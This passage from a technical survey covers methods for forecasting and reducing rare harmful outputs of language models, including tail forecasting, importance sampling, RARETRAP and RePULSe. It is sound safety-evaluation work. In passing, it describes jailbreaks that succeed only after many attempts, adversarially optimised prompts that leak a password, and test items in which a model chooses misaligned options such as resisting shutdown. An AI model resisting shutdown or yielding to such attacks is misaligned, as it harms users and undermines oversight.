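The next table gives S(k) for three invented models, each with an average harmful rate of 1%. In the first, every prompt has a rate of exactly 1%. In the second, the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 2%. In the third, they follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.01 and 0.99. Wang fitted the same type of distribution to benchmark results.

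| Tries per prompt | Every prompt at 1% | Evenly spread, 0 to 2% | Beta curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 43% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 5.0% | 93% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.5% | 91% |

In the second model, b = 1, so ten times as many tries eventually leave a tenth as many prompts without a harmful response. In the third, b is only 0.01, so new failures appear extremely slowly but never stop. Under this curve, 10,000 tries raise the share of prompts with a harmful response from 1% to about 9%. This roughly ninefold increase is within the 6- to 60-fold range measured on real models, although Wang fitted the curve to correct answers rather than refusals.

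The power law requires some prompts whose probability of a harmful response is arbitrarily close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues found no such group of prompts for Llama 3 8B in one set of safety tests. Every prompt produced a harmful response within the sampling budget, and the share that had not yet produced one fell faster than a power law. If some prompts instead have a probability of exactly zero, the curve levels off at their share. Even a long test may not be enough to distinguish that plateau from a power law with a very small exponent b.

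The three invented models look the same with one response per prompt and have the same pooled tail, but their prompt-level tails are very different. On the worst 1% of prompts, the first model responds harmfully 1% of the time, the second 2% and the third about 64%. The third is also the most consistent, with about half the within-prompt variance of the first.

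## Forecasting the worst deployment inputs from a small test

Sampling more responses to the same requests reveals little about requests outside the test, of which a deployed model may receive billions. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, that fails thousands of times in a test but works after a million attempts in deployment. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI estimates how common a behavior is by running models on deployment-like prompts, but this estimate loses resolution when the behavior is rare enough.

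*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how close each test prompt comes to producing a bad response. It then extrapolates from the prompts that come closest to forecast how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger set.

### From near misses to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. For each of M test prompts, estimate p, the probability that a sampled response is bad.
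2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Rank the prompts by score. The i-th highest score gets an estimated survival of S = i/(M + 1), where survival means the fraction of all prompts that score higher.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores.
5. Extend the line. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a, and the corresponding probability is p = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

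Suppose one prompt in 100 scores above −3 and one in 1,000 scores above −2. On a straight line through these two points, the score rises by 1 each time prompts become ten times rarer. The table extends this line beyond the test and compares it with a bell curve through the same two points.

| One prompt in | Score on the line | p on the line | p on the bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (test) | −3 | 0.000000002 | 0.000000002 |
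| 1,000 (test) | −2 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 10,000 | −1 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.43 |

An ordinary test would probably miss this risk. If the line is right, about 0.003% of responses are bad, so a test that samples one response to each of 1,000 prompts has a 97% chance of finding none. With 100,000 prompts, the chance of finding at least one is about 93%.

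The forecast of the highest p concerns the prompt-level tail, because each p averages over the responses to one prompt and the line extrapolates over prompts. It estimates an extreme quantile rather than a CVaR. The chance of at least one bad response in deployment belongs to the pooled tail, because it depends on randomness in both the prompts and the responses.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) extrapolates the risk from repeated attacks, assuming that the success probability follows a beta distribution across requests. The chance that all the attacks fail depends only on the mean success probability if each attack targets a new random request. If they all target one randomly chosen request, that chance also depends on the spread of the probabilities and shrinks as a power law in the number of attacks, as in the work of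 Schaeffer and colleagues.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in random samples. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample approaches one of three families of distribution. One of these, the Gumbel, has the cumulative distribution

F(ψ) = exp(−exp(−(ψ − μ)/β))

where μ sets its location and β its spread. Far into the upper tail, the inner exponential is small, so S = 1 − F is close to exp(−(ψ − μ)/β). Taking logarithms gives log S ≈ −ψ/β + μ/β, which is a straight line in ψ.

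The theory doesn't guarantee that a model's scores belong to the Gumbel family. Jones and colleagues offer an analogy with the scaling laws for training language models, in which the logarithm of the loss (an average of −log p over correct text) falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used. Searching more prompts for the highest p is also a kind of optimization, so −log p for the best prompt found might fall in the same way. This makes the choice of score plausible, but the case for it is mainly empirical.

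### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on misuse. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts that tried to extract harmful information. In most of these experiments, p was the probability of one particular harmful sentence or of a key word in it, because both can be computed from token probabilities without sampling. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 prompts, and most deployments had 10,000 to 90,000.

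A second set of experiments used 100,000 system prompts generated with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering many jobs and tones of voice. The tested model then answered multiple-choice questions with two options, one of which was misaligned, such as resisting a shutdown. Here p was the probability that the model chose the misaligned option.

The log-normal baseline in the next table fits a bell curve to all the test scores, so ordinary prompts largely determine its forecast. The errors are averages in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

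| Quantity forecast | Experiment | Line through top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest p in deployment | Misuse | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts with p above a threshold | Misuse | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one bad response | Misuse | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest p in deployment | Misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of prompts with p above 0.5 | Misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.10 |

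An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, which is too large for most purposes. But the errors were very uneven. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts of the highest misuse probability were within a factor of ten, which is close enough to be useful to a developer. If the average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

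The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The line's forecasts of the highest misuse probability were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. For the share of prompts above a threshold, the baseline's error grew as the test grew from 100 to 1,000 prompts, while the line's error fell slightly. The baseline's error could grow with more data because Jones and colleagues made these forecasts only when fewer than one prompt in M was above the threshold, so the larger tests were used to predict rarer events.

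A smaller experiment came closer to measuring real misuse. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each prompt, or 500 where successes were rare, and counted those that contained a key word. Over deployments of 1,000 to 10,000 prompts, the forecast of the highest p was off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming the worst deployment prompt would be no worse than the worst test prompt gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude. When the highest p was below 0.5 in the test but above 0.5 in deployment, the forecast was also above 0.5 in 75% of cases. The probabilities in this experiment were much larger than those in the main misuse experiments, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale.

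The line was not always more accurate, and the two methods had similar errors when Jones and colleagues combined ten multiple-choice questions into one measure. Forecasts from the line also helped only modestly with planning attacks on a model. They correctly predicted whether it was better to spend a fixed budget on many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was more often correct. Their accuracy rose to 79% when the two options' true results differed by more than a factor of 100.

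Estimating p by sampling can take a lot of compute. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that the forecast could use more precise estimates for individual rare events as inputs. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling, which samples bad responses more often and then corrects the estimate for this.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used harm estimates for a test set of 30% of its 7,725 prompts to reliably approximate the chance that the worst prompt in the other 70% would exceed a given level of risk. This is a much easier problem than forecasting a deployment 100 times the size of the test, because the other 70% was only about 2.3 times its size and the 7,725 prompts were paraphrases of just 309 requests.

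### Why the line can miss

All these experiments drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source. Even then, the line can go wrong. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, split the error in forecasting the highest deployment score into three main parts:

forecast − actual ≈ noise + curvature − missing group

Even if the tail is perfectly straight, the forecast is noisy because the line depends on ten randomly drawn scores. The forecast also tends to be too high, because the usual ranking rule treats the top scores as less rare than they are on average, which makes the fitted score rise too fast as prompts become rarer. On a straight tail, the average forecast from 1,000 prompts for a deployment of 100,000 would be right for a deployment of about 460,000.

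The random error in the forecast can be larger than this bias. Schwarzer and Niekum's calculations for 44 test prompts and 891 deployment prompts imply a standard deviation as large as the effect of changing the deployment size by a factor of about 20. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an earlier version of their paper, describes the bias towards over-prediction as favorable to safety. The later version warns that the bias isn't a reliable safety margin, because its size depends on the sample sizes and the shape of the tail.

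If the tail is curved, a straight-line forecast can be too high or too low. If the bell curve in the worked example were the true distribution, one prompt in 100,000 would have a p above 0.20, but the line would forecast 0.37. If scores instead rise faster than the line, the forecast is too low.

The missing-group term is the most worrying because it always makes the forecast too low. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 uses an unusual disguise that gets a bad response 99% of the time, and that all other prompts follow the line. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably contain no disguised prompts, while a deployment of 100,000 would almost certainly contain several. Extrapolating the line would still give a worst p of about 0.37, when the true value is at least 0.99. A better extrapolation method wouldn't help, because results on ordinary prompts provide no information about the disguise.

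A similar problem arises if deployment prompts differ slightly from test prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard overall measures, including KL divergence, and yet their worst cases can differ by an arbitrarily large amount when the deployment is large enough. Their construction moves a fraction 2/N of the prompts to a much riskier group, which barely changes the overall distribution but determines the worst case among N prompts.

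The forecast also failed on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They defined p as the probability that a reply began with an offensive word. They forecast from 44 prompts and repeated each setting 200 times with new random draws. For all eleven models, the median forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the actual highest p was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, and this ratio showed no steady trend with model size.

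Those figures overstate the typical error because they describe very small tests and the worst size for each model. For a similar offensive-word score in the smallest Qwen3 model, forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000, and more so with 25,000. Still, forecasts can be too low by a factor of 246, so the method needs a check on whether its assumptions hold for the model in question.

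### Training a model to fail predictably

The shape of the tail depends on the model as well as the prompts, so training can change it. Schwarzer and Niekum keep the forecasting method fixed and train the model to fit it. At each training step, they randomly divide a large set of prompts into a small "fit" set and a large "deployment" set. They draw the line through the top fit scores and measure its error on the top deployment scores:

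L = Σⱼ wⱼ (Q̂ⱼ − Yⱼ)²

Yⱼ is the j-th highest deployment score, and Q̂ⱼ is the line's forecast for that rank. The weights wⱼ make each order of magnitude of deployment size count equally. Training adjusts the model to reduce L, with a penalty for changing its ordinary behavior. Each training step draws a new split. With a fixed split, the model learned to adjust the scores of particular prompts, which did not improve forecasts for new prompts.

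This objective is flawed because the model can reduce the forecast error by becoming riskier. If the forecast is too low, the model can raise its risk on the fit prompts, and if the forecast is too high, it can raise its risk on the deployment prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum saw this happen in a password game, in which a model must keep a password secret from users who try to extract it. In an early version of training, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

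The main safeguard is a mask on the gradient, the signal that determines how training changes the model. The mask keeps the part of the gradient from each prompt's score only when following it would lower that score. This doesn't strictly guarantee lower risk on every prompt, because all prompts share the same model weights, and lowering the risk on one can raise it on another. Adding the mask to the same early recipe made the model much safer but raised the squared error from 2.9 to 6.36. The final recipe, which combined the mask with new splits at every step and longer training, improved both safety and squared error.

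In the main password experiment, 0.32% of the prompts contained text optimized to make the model leak. A test set of 44 prompts usually had no such prompts, while a deployment set of 891 usually had at least one. On passwords held out from training, the new method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, so the typical error fell from about 1.8 orders of magnitude to 0.3. Training the model directly to lower its leak probabilities and correcting the original model's forecasts afterwards each reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

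Both kinds of training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, and forecast accuracy has little practical value at probabilities that small. The probability covered only the first word of a reply, so a model could have seemed safer while leaking the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this with 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The original version leaked the password in 388 replies, while neither the version trained for accurate forecasts nor the one trained directly for low risk leaked it in any.

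Another test used an agent trained to cross an 8-by-8 grid without stepping on traps. Each layout's risk score was the agent's expected regret, which is its shortfall from the best possible result, averaged over its random choices. The forecast concerned the highest scores across layouts. Layouts full of traps made up about 0.15% of the total and were usually absent from the 96 used for the forecast.

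In the gridworld, training for accurate forecasts cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training for a higher average return cut it by a factor of 15. After a simple correction to each method's forecasts, the factors were 52 and 26. Training for accurate forecasts also cut the worst regret by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6 for ordinary training. So the gridworld gives weaker evidence than the password game that the forecast-error loss itself is necessary.

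In the first attempts on toxic WildChat prompts, the forecasts improved, but the models' replies collapsed, mostly into strings of asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum then developed a gentler version that lets a score return to its original value after training has lowered it, but penalizes any rise above that value. It also limits how much training can change the spread of the top scores. Without this limit, training can reduce the forecast error by squeezing the top scores together, even if they don't follow a line any better.

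This version reduced the squared error on held-out toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2, so the typical error fell by a little less than half. The forecast improved on 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts, and the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. The factor is much smaller than 60, but it is probably the better guide to what the method can do for a model that remains useful, since the prompts were real and the model changed little.

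### Predictable tails, good tails and consistent answers

A tail can be predictable without being good. In the early password experiment, forecasts were more accurate for a model that leaked more. Conversely, lowering every risk score by the same amount improves the tail without changing the errors of the fitted line. Training on the worst cases, for example with CVaR, is also meant to improve the tail, not the accuracy of the forecast.

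Predictability also differs from consistency. The table compares three models: a variant of model A that fails with probability 0.0001 on every prompt, a variant of model B that always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the rest, and the model from the worked example, assuming that its tail follows the line exactly.

| | Variant of A | Variant of B | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled failure rate | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00003 |
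| Within-prompt variance | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.00002 |
| p that one prompt in 1,000 reaches | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0006 |
| p that one prompt in 100,000 reaches | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.37 |

The variant of A is the least consistent of the three, but its prompt-level tail is the easiest to predict because every prompt has the same risk. An evaluator who can compute p exactly needs to test only one prompt to predict the tail. The variant of B is perfectly consistent. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably find no failures, but a deployment of 100,000 would include about ten prompts that fail every time.

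The forecast depends on near misses, which are prompts that only occasionally produce a bad response, and a perfectly consistent model has none. On a pass-or-fail measure, its probability p of a bad response is 0 or 1 for every prompt. The score −log(−log p) is infinite at both values, so a line can't be fitted. Lowering the temperature can create the same problem by reducing small probabilities to practically zero. An evaluator with access to the token probabilities could still look for near misses at temperature 1, but the forecast would then describe a different policy from the one users receive.

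## Searching for outputs too rare to sample

Near misses are one source of information about failures too rare to show up in a test. An evaluator can also make the failures common on purpose and then correct for having done so. In importance sampling, the evaluator draws outcomes from a proposal, a distribution q that produces many failures, and weights each outcome by its probability under the distribution of interest, p, relative to its probability under q:

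Pr(failure) = E_p[h(z)] = E_q[h(z) p(z)/q(z)]

Here h(z) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The two averages are equal because writing the second as a sum cancels q. If z is a response to a fixed prompt, the method measures how often that prompt fails. If z is a prompt, it measures what share of prompts fail.

Suppose a customer-support assistant answers the same prompt many times. Each response has a 0.00005 probability of leaking another customer's address and the same probability of insulting the customer, so on average one response in 10,000 fails. The table gives two possible proposals and their weights p/q.

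| Response | Model | Balanced proposal | Weight | Lopsided proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 0.00005 | 0.25 | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| Insult | 0.00005 | 0.25 | 0.0002 | 0.000001 | 50 |
| Acceptable | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.499999 | 2 |

A thousand ordinary responses would contain no failures about 90% of the time. A thousand draws from the balanced proposal would contain about 500 failures. Each has a weight of 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate is 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, with a standard error of about 3% of that value. Ordinary sampling would need ten million responses to be as precise.

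The lopsided proposal also fails half the time, but nearly all of its failures are leaks. In 99.9% of runs, a thousand draws contain no insult, and the estimate is about 0.00005, half the true value. In the other 0.1%, a single insult adds 50/1,000 = 0.05, making the estimate about 500 times too high. These errors cancel on average, so the estimator is unbiased, but that doesn't help someone who runs it only once. The standard error is still about 3% in a typical run, so it doesn't reveal the problem. If the proposal could never produce an insult, the average across runs would also be wrong.

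The ideal proposal produces only failures, in the same proportions as the model does. Every weight then equals the failure probability, so a single draw gives an exact estimate. Building this proposal requires already knowing which responses fail and how likely they are, so practical methods approximate it.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses an altered copy of the tested model that is more likely to give harmful responses. A stronger alteration produces more harmful responses but makes the copy match the original model less closely, so the method searches for the settings that bring the copy closest to the ideal proposal. On five open-weight models, 1,000 weighted responses per request gave estimates that mostly agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000 ordinary responses. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force. But the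 comparison covers only requests for which brute force found at least one harmful response, so it is weak evidence that much smaller estimates are accurate.

Paraphrasing a request sometimes changed the estimated probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, the highest estimate among 25 paraphrases of one request was 0.0015, compared with 5 × 10⁻¹² for the original wording. The direction of the difference is credible because ordinary sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates produce harmful responses in fewer tries. Its size is less certain, because a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² is too small to check by ordinary sampling and an imperfect proposal usually gives too low an estimate, as in the lopsided example.

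### Rare inputs to deterministic models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often a model outputs a particular token when its inputs are drawn at random from a precisely specified distribution. The models use greedy decoding, so they are perfectly consistent, giving the same response every time to a given input, and the whole tail lies in the inputs. For each input, the probability of outputting the target token is either 0 or 1, so a forecast that fits a line to these probabilities would have no near misses to work from. The logits still distinguish near misses, where the target token's logit is just below the highest one, from inputs where it is far below.

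Wu and Hilton tested small transformers with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of input, such as hexadecimal strings, Python code and Spanish text. They drew each token independently, so the probability of any input was the product of its tokens' probabilities. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind through each model to find the true output probabilities, then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was limited to roughly 65,536 model runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the targets even once.

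Two of the methods use importance sampling. One raises the probability of input tokens that tend to increase the target's logit, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favoring inputs with a high target logit, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the logit only when they appear together.

The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal numbers, so they don't need to find an input that produces the target. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. The second, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs the first part from each input with the second part from every other input, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

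Wu and Hilton scored an estimate p̂ of a true probability p by the loss p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1. A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. The average losses were as follows.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve on the logit gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
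| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size, and the random walk had the clearest lead on the largest model. The estimates were still rough. A method would have a loss of 1.48 if all its estimates were 3.8 times too low, or if all were 11 times too high.

The ranking also depends on a correction that a real evaluator could not make. The methods often returned an estimate of exactly zero, for which the loss is infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using a curve fitted to the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* rescored the same benchmark without this step, using a loss that stays finite at zero. The importance-sampling methods often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens. When the loss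 penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, a new method that searches the space of activations instead of text did best on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer one. When the loss penalized underestimates much more, QLD did better than the new method because QLD tends to overestimate, which is probably preferable to underestimating in a safety test.

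Search-based methods also have a more basic limit. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code designed to be impossible to reverse. No feasible search would find an input that produces a chosen code, but treating the codes as random gives an estimate of that code's probability. Extrapolation could in principle handle such cases. In practice, QLD remained worse than importance sampling even with many more samples, because the two parts of the activations are uncorrelated but not independent.

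### Reaching the tail in stages

A search can also approach a rare event through a series of less rare ones. If F₁, F₂, …, F_m are increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, then

Pr(F_m) = Pr(F₁) × Pr(F₂ | F₁) × … × Pr(F_m | F_{m−1})

An evaluator can estimate a probability of one in 1,000 from three stages of one in ten each, without waiting for a one-in-1,000 event. Methods of this kind belong to the sequential Monte Carlo family. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* introduces one for prompts, RARETRAP, and applies it to two wasteful behaviors: responses of at least 20,000 tokens and responses that repeat themselves almost completely.

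RARETRAP generates its own prompts because it needs them to follow a known distribution. For each prompt, it draws 200 numbers from a standard bell curve, and a fixed formula turns them into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a "surrogate" language model. It sends 1,000 of these prompts to the model being tested and keeps the 100 with the most severe responses, which set the first threshold. Starting from each kept prompt, it then changes the 200 numbers in small random steps. An acceptance rule keeps the numbers consistent with the original bell curve, and RARETRAP rejects any step that leads to a response below the threshold. This produces 900 new prompts, which together with the 100 kept ones approximate a sample from the worst tenth of all prompts. Repeating the procedure approximates a sample from the worst hundredth, and so on.

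For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. In the last set, about 335 of the 1,000 responses reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of a response that long is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335. The procedure took 3,700 model calls. The same number of ordinary samples would be expected to include about one response of that length.

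The next table shows the estimated probability that a response has at least 20,000 tokens, for some of the ten open-weight and two frontier models. The alternative surrogate is usually the tested model itself, but for Qwen3.8-27B and Nemotron-3.5-Lightning it is another small Qwen model.

| Tested model | Surrogate: Qwen3-0.6B | Alternative surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.000 | 1.000 |
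| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.385 | 0.995 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.072 | 0.086 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | – |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 0.0093 | 0.545 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0039 | 0.0033 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.0013 | 0.0067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.00034 | – |

In 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models, the events were common enough to estimate directly from the first 200 prompts. Changing the surrogate changed the result for Nemotron-Nano by a factor of almost 60. Using a different formula to turn numbers into tokens cut the median response of Qwen3.5-9B from the 20,003-token cap to 2,369 tokens. The prompts are random strings of tokens, so the probabilities can be used to compare models on the same strings but not to estimate how often users would see the behavior. For Claude, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts, so the figure partly reflects the filter.

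The open-weight models used greedy decoding, so their results reflect only randomness over prompts. The frontier models used their providers' default sampling, which adds randomness over responses, so their results describe the pooled tail.

In four settings, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% confidence interval from direct sampling. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* claims accuracy only for the range of probabilities in those checks. A harder case would be a failure with no milder version, such as a secret phrase that switches a model from normal to dangerous behavior. The random walk moves towards 20,000 tokens through longer and longer responses, and it would have no similar series of slightly worse responses to follow to the phrase.

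### Training against sampled failures

Once an evaluator can sample failures efficiently, a developer can train on them. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) do this in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* with a method called RePULSe, which works on the response-level tail. Ordinary reinforcement learning samples responses from the model and adjusts their probabilities according to their rewards. It directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when it samples one, which happens less often as the model improves.

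RePULSe therefore also trains on responses from a distribution σ that favors low rewards:

σ(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) exp(−β r(x, y))

This is the distribution that the adversary chooses in the dual form of entropic risk. At each step, training moves the model in the direction

E_π[(r − b) ∇log π(y | x)] − α E_σ[∇log π(y | x)]

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning, with b as a baseline that reduces noise. The second term lowers the probability of responses drawn from σ, and α sets how strongly it does so.

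The second term has a simple interpretation. E_σ[∇log π] is the gradient of log E_π[exp(−βr)], and entropic risk R_β is −1/β times that logarithm. With exact samples from σ, the two terms together therefore maximise

E_π[r] + αβ R_β(r)

for each prompt. RePULSe is thus risk-averse training that adds a multiple of the response-level entropic risk to the mean. Zhao and colleagues generally found that β between 5 and 30 worked best. At β = 5, σ multiplies a response's relative probability by about 148 for each point of lost reward, so the second term acts mostly on the worst responses and is far from a simple penalty on variance.

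Sampling from σ is difficult. CVaR policy gradients, which train on the worst fraction of sampled responses, have the same shortage of bad samples. RePULSe trains a second language model to approximate σ and updates it as the main model changes. It corrects the second model's samples with importance weights, rescaled to sum to 1 because the normalising constant of σ is unknown.

Zhao and colleagues first tested RePULSe on DistilGPT2, with one prompt and responses of at most two tokens, so that they could compute the probability of a swear word almost exactly. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly and then stalled, while RePULSe kept reducing it. Average reward was nearly the same for every method. The reward measured only toxicity, and by the end the model was completing "This man is a" with phrases like "member member".

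The larger experiments used SmolLM-135M-Instruct with responses of up to 20 tokens and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with up to 100. A reward model scored each response, and those below a low cut-off counted as bad. Because RePULSe samples from two models, its main model received only half as many updates as the other methods. Even so, it gave a better trade-off between average return and bad responses than the standard reinforcement learning methods PPO and REINFORCE. It also beat a version of REINFORCE with an extra penalty on low rewards, and a version of RePULSe without the second model. For SmolLM, the advantage appeared only where bad responses were already rare.

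The results were similar for CVaR, but these measurements rest on few responses. For SmolLM, the CVaR covered the worst 0.01% of 50,000 test responses, which is five responses per training run. For Llama, it covered the worst 0.3% of 10,000, or 30. RePULSe trains on the tail of each prompt separately, but both measurements pool responses across prompts, so they don't distinguish improvement on most prompts from improvement mainly on a few bad ones.

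The return is the reward r minus a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the policy with the highest average return is proportional to π₀(y | x) exp(r/λ). This policy gives some probability to every response that the original model could produce, including the bad ones. Any policy that makes bad responses less likely must therefore have a lower average return.

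How much lower depends on λ. When one response scores 10 points worse than another, the best policy divides the original model's odds of giving the worse one rather than the better one by e⁵⁰ at λ = 0.2 (SmolLM's value), but by only about 148 at λ = 2 (Llama's value). The best policy for SmolLM should therefore give almost no bad responses, so most of those that remain probably reflect imperfect training. For Llama, even the best policy could give a substantial share of bad responses.

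Zhao and colleagues chose fairly strong penalties so that training would nearly finish on their limited computing budget. With weaker penalties and unfinished training, RePULSe did much worse than methods that made twice as many updates. It may therefore be most useful late in training, when further ordinary updates bring little improvement.

### What each method needs

| Method | Source of randomness | Distribution of prompts | Access to the model | Scorer |
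|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* | Responses | None, one fixed prompt | Weights | Judge of harm |
| Importance sampling by Wu and Hilton | Prompts | Exact probability of each input | Logits and gradients | Exact match with a token |
| QLD | Prompts | Random samples | Activations | Exact match with a token |
| RARETRAP | Prompts, or both for frontier models | Artificial, built from a bell curve | Responses only | Graded measure of severity |
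| RePULSe | Responses | A set of training prompts | Weights, for training | Reward model |

No formula gives the probability of a real user's prompt. Wu and Hilton suggest drawing inputs from a separate generative model, which would supply the probabilities. The estimate would then apply to that model's prompts instead of users' prompts, and Schwarzer and Niekum's proof shows how much a slight mismatch can matter in the extreme tail.

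The access a method requires matters more to outside evaluators than to the model's developer. An outside evaluator can run RARETRAP on a commercial model but usually can't use a method that needs weights, activations or exact response probabilities.

A judge's false alarms, already a problem in deep sampling, can distort the estimate even more in importance sampling because of the weights. In the customer-support example, an acceptable response from the balanced proposal has a weight of 2, while a real failure has a weight of 0.0002. One false alarm among a thousand draws would add 0.002 to the estimate, which is 20 times the true failure rate.

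## Training on the worst fraction of responses

RePULSe keeps the mean reward in its objective and adds a term for bad responses. Several other methods make CVaR the objective instead and train mainly on the worst fraction of the model's responses. This may also make the model more consistent, depending on whether that fraction is taken from the responses to each prompt or from a batch of responses to different prompts.

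These methods modify reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps. Developers fine-tune a model on good example responses. People then compare pairs of responses, and a separate reward model learns to give each response a number r, so that the probability of people preferring response 1 to response 2 is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred. In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy π to maximise

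E[r(x, y)] − λ E[log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))]

Here π₀ is the reference model, usually the one from the first step. The second term, λ times the KL divergence of π from π₀, penalises drift from the reference model. Without it, the policy tends to exploit errors in the reward model, and its responses get worse while their scores rise. Subtracting the penalty from each response's reward gives a regularised reward G = r − λ log(π/π₀), and ordinary RLHF maximises the mean of G. This training is risk-neutral, meaning that many good responses can make up for a terrible one.

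### The gradient of a tail

Improving CVaR by gradient ascent is harder than improving a mean, because a change in the policy also moves the edge of the tail. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, worked out how to account for this. Let f be the probability density of the reward and q its quantile at level a. For continuous rewards,

a · CVaR_a = ∫ z f(z) dz, over z ≤ q

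Differentiating with respect to the policy's parameters gives one term for the change in f and one for the movement of q:

a ∇CVaR_a = ∫ z ∇f(z) dz + q f(q) ∇q

The tail always contains a fraction a of the outcomes, so its total probability doesn't change:

0 = ∫ ∇f(z) dz + f(q) ∇q

Multiplying this line by q and subtracting it from the one above removes the unknown ∇q. Since ∇f = f ∇log f, and only the policy's part of the probability depends on the parameters, the result is

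∇CVaR_a = E[(r − q) ∇log π(y | x) | r ≤ q]

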